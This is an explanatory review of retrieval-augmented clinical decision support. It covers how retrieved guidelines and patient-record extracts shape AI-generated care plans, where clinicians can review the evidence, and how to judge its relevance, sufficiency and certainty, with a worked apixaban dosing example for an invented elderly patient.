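# Human review of retrieved evidence in retrieval-augmented clinical decision support

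## How retrieved evidence reaches a care plan and where a clinician can check it

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis, test or treatment for a particular patient. Some recent systems use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to an input. On its own, the model answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and which nobody can trace to a source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents or extracts from the patient's record and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

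That answer may be a care plan, which sets out the proposed treatment, tests, monitoring and follow-up for one patient's diagnosis. A plan can be bad because the search was poor or because the model misused good results. A clinician can check the search results before the model writes the plan (evidence review) or check the finished plan and its citations (answer review). Most published studies concern answer review, so much of the case for evidence review rests on reasoning about how these systems work.

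### From guideline to plan

Before the system is used for any patient, developers split each document into passages, because a guideline can run to hundreds of pages and the model should receive the paragraph that bears on the case. A cut at a fixed number of words might leave a drug recommendation in one passage and its exception for kidney disease in the next, and a search could then return the recommendation without the exception. In *MED-COPILOT*, Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) built a prototype assistant on 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. They made each passage a single recommendation, decision step or clinical scenario, and stored its source and section title with it.

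The system must build a search query from the clinician's question and details in the patient's record. Abbreviations can make the query ambiguous. For example, "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) therefore propose translating the query into standard medical terms before the search begins. Their framework is a design without a prototype.

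Ranking comes next, and *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* sets out a common method. Software converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the query, and then computes the cosine similarity between the query *q* and each passage *i*:

sim(*q*, *i*) = (*v*_q · *v*_i) / (‖*v*_q‖ ‖*v*_i‖)

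where *v*_q and *v*_i are the two embeddings. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system sorts the passages by this score and hands the top *k* to the model, with *k* a number that the developer chooses. These passages, plus any extracts from the record, make up the retrieved set for that case.

A passage ranked *k* + 1 has no influence on the plan, however much it matters to the patient. The score measures only how closely a passage resembles the query, so a withdrawn guideline may score as high as the one that replaced it.

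Finally, the model writes the plan from the case and the retrieved evidence. In Alu and Oluwadare's design, each claim carries a reference to a source document, and a log records the query, the retrieved evidence and the answer for later inspection. The reference shows the reader where to look but does not guarantee that the passage supports the claim, and Alu and Oluwadare list citation accuracy among the open problems.

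### Published evidence and the patient's record

Suppose a 78-year-old woman needs a drug to prevent blood clots, and the right dose depends on how well her kidneys work. A justified plan needs a dosing rule from published evidence (guidelines, trials, drug references) and a recent kidney test from her record. The system searches these two sources separately, and they are prone to different kinds of errors.

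*Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, notes that RAG introduces its own failures when the sources are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant. For example, the store of published evidence could lack the dosing rule or still contain an old edition. Such a fault affects every patient whose case raises the same question, and a single repair can fix it for all of them.

Faults in the record are more specific to the patient. The woman's latest kidney test may sit in another hospital's system, or the search may return a normal result from before her kidney function declined. Updating the guideline library would not help, and probably only someone who knows her or opens her chart will notice. The two kinds of fault can also compound each other. If the query draws on the record and the record extract omits her kidney function, the search may miss the rule on reduced doses.

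Research has drawn more on published evidence than on patient records. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 health-care studies and found that 119 used public sources, alone or mixed with others. Only 21 explicitly searched material from electronic health records.

### MedPlan, a pipeline in two stages

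MedPlan belongs to that smaller group. Hsu, Dao and colleagues (2025) developed it with a hospital in Taiwan and describe it in *MEDPLAN*. The system searches only past clinical notes, not guidelines or journals. Its design follows SOAP, a format many doctors use for their notes: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment (what the doctor thinks is wrong) and plan.

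One model writes the assessment and another then writes the plan. For the assessment, the system fetches the patient's 20 most recent notes and also searches other patients' notes for similar cases. A fast search by keyword and embedding finds 80 candidates, then a slower model compares each one directly with the current case and keeps ten. For the plan, the system searches other patients' notes again, with the finished assessment as part of the query, and retrieves ten notes, including the plans doctors wrote.

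Hsu and colleagues scored the output with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording overlaps with the plan the doctor actually wrote. One of their models, trained on the hospital's notes, scored 0.053 without retrieval, 0.291 with the patient's own earlier notes, 0.307 with other patients' notes as well, and 0.315 when it wrote an assessment first. Nearly all of the gain came from the patient's own history. This is encouraging, but follow-up plans often repeat earlier plans, so some of the overlap may be text the model copied from earlier notes. A high BLEU score therefore does not show whether a plan is good or only similar to earlier ones.

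Because the assessment comes before the plan, a wrong assessment directs the second search towards patients with the wrong condition, and the resulting plan will then agree with the notes retrieved for it. MedPlan's prototype lets the physician correct the assessment and generate the plan again, with fresh retrieval. This check is useful but falls short of evidence review, because the physician changes what the search returns without judging any of the returned notes. The fixed window of 20 notes can also miss old but important facts, such as a drug allergy that a doctor recorded only at a much earlier visit.

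### Where the clinician can step in

Evidence review takes place before the model writes the plan. The clinician reads the retrieved evidence and decides whether it contains what this patient's plan needs. She might discard an outdated passage, add a missing test result or have the system search again.

Current advice to doctors amounts to answer review. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* recommends that physicians prefer tools that cite sources and then vet those sources themselves. Software can help with this review. In UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE*, a program audits a finished AI care plan against a body of full-text evidence and flags safety hazards to the clinician. The trial measures the accuracy of the flags and the alert burden, which is the number of warnings a clinician must handle per encounter. Similarly, *EviGen* (2026) marks doubtful steps in a model's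 written reasoning, on the grounds that clinicians short of time may miss errors.

Answer review examines the text that will affect the patient, so it can catch a mistake whatever its origin. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary information. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this among nine ophthalmologists in India who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. When the doctors could edit a language model's drafts directly, they changed 34 of the 144. Most drafts were accurate, so a low rate of editing is not a fault in itself. But doctors reported leaving advice alone if it was "not completely wrong". One kept a draft's advice that patients wait a week before washing their hair, although he would have said two weeks.

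In the same study, doctors spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft, compared with 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch, but the drafts they edited took 50 seconds. Almost all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. The study didn't involve retrieval, so it bears only on answer review. Still, evidence review seems open to the same risk, because a clinician who approves lists of passages all day may well stop reading them.

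The remaining option is for clinicians to review only the cases that software defers, meaning those it passes to a clinician instead of accepting its own output. Deferral differs from abstention, in which the system produces no plan because the evidence is insufficient. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gives an example of abstention in diagnosis. As each new piece of clinical evidence arrives, a model either proposes a diagnosis or requests more evidence. A separate call to a model checks each proposal and must cite matching evidence from the patient's record. If no proposal passes before the evidence runs out, the system records the case as unanswered, and a clinician sees it only if someone has arranged for that.

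Other systems still answer when there is too little evidence or the evidence is too weak. The software in *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tests for both problems and, if it finds either, makes a prediction from the patient's record alone. Unless the screen marks such a prediction, the clinician cannot tell it from a better-supported answer.

Deferral spares clinicians the easy cases, which is a large advantage in a busy clinic, but it works only if the deferral rule picks out the right cases. A rule that counts passages and adds up their scores can rate ten excellent passages as strong evidence even if they are about the wrong aspect of a case.

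### The argument over checking before the plan exists

In the example of the woman who needs a blood thinner, the search could miss the rule on kidney function. The model would then write a fluent plan with the standard dose and cite a genuine guideline that recommends it. A reviewer who checked every citation would find them all accurate, because the error comes from a missing passage. A clinician who reviews the retrieved passages before any plan exists is asking what this patient's plan requires, so she may notice that none of the ten passages mentions kidneys.

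The chance to catch omissions is the best argument for evidence review, but it is easy to overstate. A list of passages doesn't show what is missing, so the clinician has to know what to expect. Clinicians can also find omissions in finished answers. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians examined 20 cases in which a language model had recommended a form of breathing support. The recommendations matched the guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with only 65% of them and found clinically important information missing in six cases. Output that follows guidelines can therefore omit important information, and doctors can notice this in a deliberate chart review, though it is much less clear whether they would do so between two appointments.

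Evidence review also cannot catch errors that a model makes in using the evidence. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on clinician-vetted questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The models still made errors when given the authoritative passages. A clinician could approve a perfect set of retrieved passages and still receive a wrong plan, so somebody must also read the plan, and evidence review adds to that work rather than replacing it.

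A second check takes time in every case, including the many in which the search went well, and clinicians may not have that time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote discharge documents either from scratch or by correcting a model's drafts. Correcting drafts saved an estimated 59 seconds per summary, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost, and referral letters took longer with drafts than without. The trial did not involve care plans, and the physicians had no retrieved evidence to judge. Still, if one check can use up most of the time that automation saves, adding a second needs a good justification.

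A more difficult objection is that the clinician may have to repeat the search. To judge whether the system retrieved the right ten passages, she needs some idea of what else it could have found. A specialist may already know this, but a generalist treating an unfamiliar condition would have to look it up, and the system would then save her little work. Judging passages also takes skill. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used 18 experts for its grading. Evidence review looks most promising where a single missing fact would change the plan and the clinician can name that fact in advance, as with the kidney test.

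### How much direct research exists

Six searches in October 2026 (three of arXiv, two of PubMed, one of the web) found no controlled trial that isolates the effect of clinician review before generation. The arXiv and PubMed searches covered only 2025 and 2026, and none covered a trial registry, so an older or unpublished trial may exist. This gap is unsurprising given the surrounding literature. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 47 assessed retrieval separately from the final answer, 17 included a workflow pilot or user study, and two were prospective clinical studies.

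The closest prototype is MED-COPILOT. Its user can inspect the retrieved guidelines and the records of similar patients, and can switch off either source before the model writes, but only as a whole. Chen and colleagues tested the system on note completion and medical exam questions. On one set of exam questions, one model's accuracy rose from 84.6% without retrieval to 91.2% with both sources on. No clinician took part in those tests, so they don't show whether a person would choose well between the sources.

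The closest study with users comes from outside patient care. In *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), nine medical experts steered a system that reads and summarises research papers. The experts saw a map of all the candidate papers and could drag the system's pointer to a relevant one it had passed over. With GPT-4o as the model, the share of relevant papers that the system identified rose from 71.1% without human steering to 98.5% with it, and expert ratings of the finished reviews rose by 27.2%. The map probably helped because it showed the experts what the system had not read, which a list of the top ten passages does not do. But the experts could also rewrite the inclusion criteria and change the form of the summaries, so the improvement in quality can't be attributed to the choice of papers alone. A session took about an hour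 and a half, compared with a few minutes for the system on its own.

One randomised trial has some relevance to the timing of review. *From Tool to Teammate* compared clinicians who received an AI's opinion before forming their own with clinicians who received it afterwards. Overall diagnostic scores were 85% and 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better. The trial varied when clinicians saw the AI's answer, so the result concerns the finished output and not the evidence behind it.

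## What makes retrieved evidence inadequate

A clinician who reviews a set of retrieved evidence has to know what makes it adequate. Four common standards are relevance, support, sufficiency and correctness, and a set can meet one but fail another.

### Relevance, support, sufficiency and correctness

Each standard depends on what the plan needs. A required item is a fact that the retrieved set must contain for the plan to be justified. For the 78-year-old woman who needs an anticoagulant (a drug to prevent blood clots), required items include her recent kidney function and the dosing rule.

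A passage is relevant if it bears on at least one required item. The sentence "kidney function affects the dose of many anticoagulants" is relevant, but it doesn't give enough information to choose a dose. A passage supports a particular claim if it substantiates that claim when read on its own, as the manufacturer's dosing table does for a claim about the dose.

Retrieved evidence is sufficient when the set as a whole contains enough to justify a plan for the patient. A dosing table contains nothing about a particular woman's kidneys, so the set also needs her kidney test and every other required item. Even then, the plan could be wrong. If the laboratory swapped two blood samples, the set would look complete and lead to a dangerous dose.

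*SURE-RAG* (2026) scores each passage against a claim but treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set. Removing one needed passage from a complete set makes the rest insufficient, even though each remaining passage is as good as before.

Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose a method for teaching medical students to check AI answers claim by claim. Students choose among six judgments for each claim: directly supported, supported with qualification, extrapolatory, contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. They warn that agreement with a source does not prove a claim true. A claim that the source never addresses may also be true, but the student needs another source before relying on it.

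### The definition of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave sufficiency the technical definition that later work builds on. The context is the text that the model receives along with a question. It is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" here means of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place as its answer.

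The test doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, so it can be used before the model has written anything. For the same reason, a context containing a wrong answer can count as sufficient. Context can count as insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about his train from Paris to Marseille would establish that he lives in France.

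Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult examples by whether the context was sufficient, and a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used Gemini to study other models. Adding retrieved text made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing correctly. The study used general-knowledge questions and 2024 models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current clinical systems.

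When raters apply the definition to a care plan, the hardest part is deciding what the evidence must cover, and the definition leaves that to them. A passage with a drug's standard dose is enough to answer "What is the dose of this drug?" but not "What dose should this woman take?" A rater who doesn't know that kidney function affects the dose could easily accept the passage for the second question too.

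Much of the later work argues against the yes-or-no label. *CLADE* (2026) examines evidence that narrows the answer without settling it. Joren and colleagues noticed such evidence but grouped it with the insufficient cases. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) considers questions that the evidence only partly covers, where a model should answer the covered part and abstain on the rest. For example, a clinician might ask for a dose and a monitoring schedule, and the search might find only the schedule.

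*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) proposes the method closest to a clinician's checklist. Its software identifies what a question requires, then returns either a set of evidence that meets those requirements with nothing superfluous, or a list of the requirements still unmet. Its guarantees hold only if the software has identified the requirements correctly, which is probably harder for questions about a sick patient than for the encyclopaedia-style questions in the paper's tests.

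Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested whether models can detect missing evidence without help. They instructed 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused many of the questions they could have answered (up to 29.7%). The models were fairly small and the questions were not clinical. But similarity search always returns its top *k* passages, even when the library doesn't contain the answer, so the underlying problem applies to any system that relies on it.

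### Off-topic passages and missing items

The simplest fault is a passage that covers the right disease but not the aspect the query asked about. Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, searched a store of online conversations between doctors and patients. In their example, a query about the early signs of breast cancer may return text about its causes. A clinician can spot this at a glance, so a few such passages do little harm beyond taking time to read, unless they push a needed passage out of the top *k*.

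Missing items are harder to spot. For a question about a medicine, Colson and Ballard say a student must verify the indication, dose, organ function, interactions, contraindications, pregnancy and age. These facts are often in different documents. A guideline may name the drug but not the dose, which is on the manufacturer's label.

ClinicBot, a prototype that answers questions using the American Diabetes Association's 2025 guideline, has a safeguard against such gaps. It selects the guideline section that fits the question and refuses to answer if that section lacks enough evidence. Yet the demonstration example in *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) contains an error. The system reports prediabetes for a man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL, although the recommendation it retrieved defines prediabetes as 100–125 mg/dL. The threshold for diabetes is 126 mg/dL, but this does not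 appear in the evidence the paper describes. The refusal rule did not stop the answer because the system had plenty of relevant text. A clinician reviewing the retrieved evidence could have caught the problem by asking where the diabetes criteria were.

### Indirect evidence and low certainty

Evidence is indirect when its patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the case at hand. A trial of an antidepressant that excluded pregnant women is indirect evidence for a pregnant patient, and a trial that measured bone density is indirect evidence about fractures. Indirect evidence can still be useful, but the clinician has to judge whether the difference is likely to change the result, and a similarity score does not help with that judgment.

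Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true effect. GRADE, a method that many guideline groups use, rates it as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers rate all the studies of one outcome together. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious concern in any of five domains, or by two levels for a very serious one.

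| GRADE domain | What lowers the rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | Doctors who judged the outcomes knew which drug each patient took |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ without a good explanation | One trial finds fewer strokes and another finds more |
| Indirectness | Different patients, treatments or outcomes | The trials enrolled only people with healthy kidneys |
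| Imprecision | Too few patients or events | The confidence interval includes both benefit and harm |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies never appeared | All the published trials are small and favourable |

Suppose three randomised trials suggest that a drug prevents strokes, but they enrolled few patients and nobody over 70. For a 78-year-old, reviewers might lower the certainty of this evidence from high to low, taking off one level for imprecision and one for indirectness. Reviewers can also raise the certainty of evidence from observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large.

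A clinician can't fully rate the certainty of evidence from a single retrieved abstract, because inconsistency and publication bias only show up across studies. She needs the rating from a systematic review or guideline, but the search may have returned the recommendation without its rating. She should also distinguish certainty from the strength of a recommendation, because a guideline panel may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence, for example when patients would probably die without it.

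### Outdated and contradictory evidence

For years cardiologists used stents to open narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. The COURAGE trial and later the ISCHEMIA trial found that adding the procedure to drug treatment did not prevent deaths in these patients. In Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, the graduate student Alex Knapp notes that a search soon after COURAGE would have found more papers for stenting than against it. Retrieval systems that rank papers by similarity favour whichever view the literature repeats most often.

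Giving newer documents more weight would help with reversals like this one, but a small new study could then displace a large older trial. Withdrawn guidelines are easier to deal with if the library records their status.

Current documents can also conflict with each other. In the United States, the main cardiology bodies advise most adults with high blood pressure to aim for less than 130/80 mmHg, while the American Academy of Family Physicians advises less than 140/90. If the search returns only one of these recommendations, the clinician can't tell from the results that the target is disputed.

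Knapp also credits Javadi and colleagues with finding that the accuracy of RAG falls by up to 20% when retrieved documents contradict each other, but their study doesn't show this. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) collected research abstracts for six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines. Five language models answered the questions from five abstracts at a time. In one condition, these were the abstracts that ranked highest for similarity to the question, with some weight for recency. In the others, they were the abstracts that an automatic classifier rated as contradicting the rest of the pool most, or least.

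Javadi and colleagues compared the answers with official Australian consumer leaflets. Their main measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words, so an accurate answer in different words scores badly. The 20% is the relative fall in one model's score: Mixtral scored 0.163 with the most similar abstracts and 0.131 with the most contradictory. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2% across the five models, but the scores in its results table give an average of about 12%.

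Even that figure overstates the effect of contradiction. The least contradictory abstracts also scored about 9% below the most similar ones, so most of the fall probably came from using less relevant or older abstracts. The classifier also gave 29% of the abstracts an average contradiction score of at least 0.8 out of 1, which seems too high to reflect real medical disagreement. The study offers some evidence that conflicting passages make answers worse, but the effect looks small, and it didn't measure clinical accuracy.

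Plainly wrong passages seem to do more damage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), one model scored 86.3% on neutrally worded health questions with no documents. Its score rose to 92.8% with helpful documents and fell to 62.0% with harmful ones.

### Facts about the patient

Problems with published evidence can make a retrieved set inadequate, but so can missing facts about the patient. For example, a man with pneumonia may have a serious penicillin allergy that is recorded only in a scanned letter. If the system doesn't retrieve that letter, it may return a correct pneumonia guideline that recommends penicillin, which could kill him.

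In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems recognise when a record can't settle a question. They built 750 cases from real hospital records, each with a question about past care, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. A system could answer yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case was medically ambiguous. More evidence could resolve a case that lacks data, but an ambiguous one needs expert judgment even after a full search.

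The best of 16 systems reached the right verdict in 76.1% of cases. All 16 were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have deferred than to defer when a definite answer was available. The systems were auditing past care, not writing care plans, but a system that writes plans could well have the same tendency.

A fact can also be present and belong to the wrong patient, encounter or date:

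- **Wrong patient.** Some systems, including MedPlan, retrieve notes from similar patients. Another woman's tolerance of a drug could end up in this woman's plan.
- **Wrong encounter.** A doctor may have stopped a blood pressure drug for three days during an episode of dehydration. Out of context, the hospital note suggests that the patient should not take it.
- **Wrong date.** A kidney test from before the woman's decline would give false reassurance.

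Such extracts are dangerous because each one is relevant to a required item and seems to settle it. The reviewer can catch the error only if the screen shows the patient, visit and date each extract came from.

### Four labels for a claim

Reviewers need a short way to record what they find, such as the four labels Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* A claim is labeled *supported* if the retrieved passages back it, *refuted* if they contradict it, *ambiguous* if they conflict with each other, and *no evidence* if they don't settle it either way.

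Huang and colleagues applied the labels to claims from finished answers, so their results concern answer review. A clinician could also use the labels in evidence review by applying them to each required item. The separate label for conflict is useful there because "no evidence" is a reason to search again, whereas another search may not resolve an ambiguous item, which someone has to weigh. Joren and colleagues' definition can class both kinds of item as "insufficient".

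Software assigns these labels poorly. Huang and colleagues tested it on answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the errors. With the best search method and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the software labeled only 25.6% of the errors "refuted". Counting every label except "supported" as a warning raised the share caught to 55.8%, but fewer than half of those warnings were right. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in one fact-checking contest outside medicine, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

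Huang and colleagues had another model judge each retrieved passage on five criteria: whether it concerned the right subject, fitted the patient group, came from a trustworthy study, took a clear position on the claim, and remained intact after the document was split. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best method met all five. The test is demanding, and a passage that fails it may still be of some use.

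### Counting what the search found

Three measures summarise a search. Each looks at the first *k* passages:

precision@*k* = relevant passages among the first *k* / *k*

coverage@*k* = required items that at least one of the first *k* passages supports / all required items

miss@*k* = cases with no relevant passage among the first *k* / all cases

Precision measures how much of what the clinician reads is worthwhile, and coverage measures how much of what the plan needs was retrieved. Miss@*k* is the share of cases in which the search failed completely, so for a single case it can only be 0 or 1.

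Coverage matters most for a care plan and is also the hardest to measure, because someone must first list the required items. If the list omits kidney function, retrieved evidence that also omits it can still score 100%.

### A worked case

The 78-year-old woman can now have some numbers. She is invented, but the trial and the drug labels are real. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. She weighs 66 kg, and her blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is 2.4 mg/dL. Doctors estimate creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a woman gives:

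(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine) = (62 × 66 × 0.85) / (72 × 2.4) ≈ 20 mL/min

The patient has severe impairment, and her doctor is considering the anticoagulant apixaban. The plan has six required items: a reason to treat, her current kidney function, the right dose, the drug's benefits and harms in patients like her, her other medicines, and any recent bleeding. The search returns eight passages.

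| Rank | Retrieved passage | Required item | Does it support the item for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline advising an anticoagulant at her level of stroke risk | Reason to treat | Yes |
| 2 | Summary of ARISTOTLE, a large trial of apixaban against warfarin | Benefits and harms | Only indirectly |
| 3 | European label: 2.5 mg twice daily for a clearance of 15–29 mL/min | Dose | Yes, but it conflicts with passage 4 |
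| 4 | US label: 5 mg twice daily, or 2.5 mg if two of these apply: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | Dose | Yes, but it conflicts with passage 3 |
| 5 | Last week's creatinine and weight | Kidney function | Yes |
| 6 | This month's medication list | Other medicines | Yes |
| 7 | Discharge letter from three years ago: no history of bleeding | Recent bleeding | No, it is too old |
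| 8 | Review of the genetics of atrial fibrillation | None | No |

Seven of the eight passages are relevant, so precision@8 is 7/8, or 88%. If the trial counts as support, the passages cover every item except recent bleeding, and coverage@8 is 5/6, or 83%. If the system had stopped at five passages, precision would have been 100% but coverage only 4/6, or 67%. A longer list often covers more of what the clinician needs but also gives her more to read that she doesn't need.

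The retrieved set is insufficient despite its coverage score of 83%, because coverage weights every item equally and the missing item could rule out the plan. If the patient went to another hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer last month, starting apixaban now might be a serious mistake.

Two of the covered items are also weaker than they look. ARISTOTLE found fewer strokes and less major bleeding with apixaban than with warfarin, but it excluded patients with a creatinine clearance below 25 mL/min. The trial is good evidence about apixaban, but it is only indirect evidence about this patient because her clearance of 20 mL/min would have excluded her.

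The labels also differ on her dose. Under the European label, she should take 2.5 mg twice daily. Under the US label, she meets only the creatinine criterion out of three, so her dose is 5 mg twice daily. If she weighed 60 kg or were two years older, her dose would be 2.5 mg under both labels.

A stricter reviewer would therefore mark the trial evidence as "no evidence" for this patient, which lowers coverage to 4/6. If she also did not count the dose while the labels conflict, coverage would fall to 3/6. Coverage for the same eight passages can be 83%, 67% or 50%, depending on how strictly the reviewer interprets "support". A coverage figure means little unless the people reporting it explain how they chose that interpretation.

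### Whether one gap should stop the plan

Some designs would let a single critical gap block the plan, so that a high average score couldn't hide it. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (Farzi, Kipps and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for digital twins, computer models that predict how a particular patient would respond to a treatment. A prediction fails if it fails any mandatory check, however well it does on the others. If it fails none but some check remains unresolved, the result is "indeterminate". It passes only if it passes every check. Under this rule, the woman's plan would be indeterminate until someone found out whether she had bled recently.

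Strict rules for judging evidence can also block good treatment plans. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes software that judges whether retrieved text is sufficient to answer general-knowledge questions. The software wrongly accepted only 6.44% of the insufficient sets of text, but it wrongly rejected 31.60% of the sufficient ones. That many false alarms would be hard to tolerate in a clinic, where delaying treatment can also be dangerous. For example, a patient who needs an anticoagulant remains exposed to a stroke every week she goes without it.

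In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) measured a similar trade-off with clinical questions. Four language models answered each question twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a definite answer if it was not. The second instruction reduced unsafe overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, but it also reduced correct diagnoses on cases with complete information from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop in correct diagnoses was almost zero for GPT-5.5 but 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

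These figures need some caution. A language model scored the answers, and the improvement in safety was only 13.1 points when a second model scored them. The preprint comes from a single author at a company, and the experiment involved no retrieval. It still bears directly on the choice between flagging and blocking, because flagging alone seems to help, but much less than flagging combined with an instruction to hold back. Asking models to list what was missing reduced overconfident answers by 9.0 points, and adding the instruction to hold back reduced them by another 14.8.

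Different gaps probably need different rules. It makes sense to block the plan when the missing item could change it and someone can obtain the item in time. Recent bleeding, for example, could change the plan, and the doctor can ask the patient or telephone the other hospital. The block can also be partial. By the logic of *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the system could write the monitoring schedule and leave the choice of drug open.

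Searching for trial evidence on the rival drugs dabigatran, rivaroxaban and edoxaban would not help, because their main trials excluded patients with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min. If the system blocked every plan that lacked direct trial evidence, it would never produce a plan for this woman, and leaving her untreated is also a decision with risks.

Before accepting that no better evidence exists, someone should check that the search was thorough, because a badly worded query or a library with gaps can also produce an empty result. A specialist, pharmacist or librarian may know where else to look. If nothing turns up, the plan can go ahead with a clear statement that the best evidence comes from patients with healthier kidneys, the two labels give different doses, and certainty is low. The doctor can then discuss the options with the patient, including warfarin and no anticoagulant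 at all, and agree how soon to check her kidneys and blood count again.

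## Studies in which clinicians graded retrieved passages

In the apixaban example, one person listed six required items and checked eight passages against them. Researchers can do the same for hundreds of cases to measure how often a search finds what it should, and can have two people grade the same passages to see whether they agree. Most studies don't assess retrieval separately. Of the 47 in Zhao and colleagues' review that did, 32 reported recall, the share of the relevant material that the search found, and 23 reported precision. Eight reported mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all queries, where a query scores 1 if its first relevant passage is first in the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

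Each of these measures depends on a decision about which passages are relevant, so it matters who decided and how consistently. People evaluated some part of the system in 94 of the review's 157 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Kim and colleagues give a much fuller account in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, published in November 2025.

### Three stages of grading

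Kim and colleagues used 200 questions, half sent by patients to an online consultation service and half taken from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the search model MedCPT retrieved 16 passages from a library of PubMed articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a collection of review articles for clinicians. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then answered every question once with the passages and once without, which produced 800 answers.

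Each question had a reference answer, broken down into "must-have statements" that a correct answer has to contain. For the patients' questions, physicians had written the answers and people had marked the essential statements before the study began. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split the published explanations into statements and chose the essential ones. The 200 questions had 1,925 must-have statements, or nearly ten each.

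Graders first compared every retrieved passage with every must-have statement for its question (30,800 pairs) and marked whether the passage supported the statement fully, partially or not at all. They then identified which passages the models had cited in their answers (26,032 comparisons). Finally, they scored the answers for factuality by marking 15,970 individual claims as true or false, and for completeness by checking whether each answer contained each must-have statement (7,700 checks).

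These add up to 80,502 judgments by 18 people. Kim and colleagues describe all 18 as medical experts, but the nine who graded passages were medical students and graduates, who probably had little experience of treating patients. The other nine were residents and fellows, and they graded only the answers.

### What the search found

Most of the passages were of no use for the question. The results for all 16 passages were:

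| Measure | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant (precision@16) | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Must-have statements with support (coverage@16) | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| Questions with no relevant passage (miss@16) | 25% | 37% | 31% |

For a typical question, three or four of the 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and all 16 together lacked support for two-thirds of what the answer needed. The top result was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam-style ones.

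The weaker results on exam-style questions suggest that retrieval may also work poorly for care plans. These questions describe a patient's history, symptoms and test results at length, and Kim and colleagues think this detail makes the search less accurate. A query that draws on a real patient's record would probably be just as detailed.

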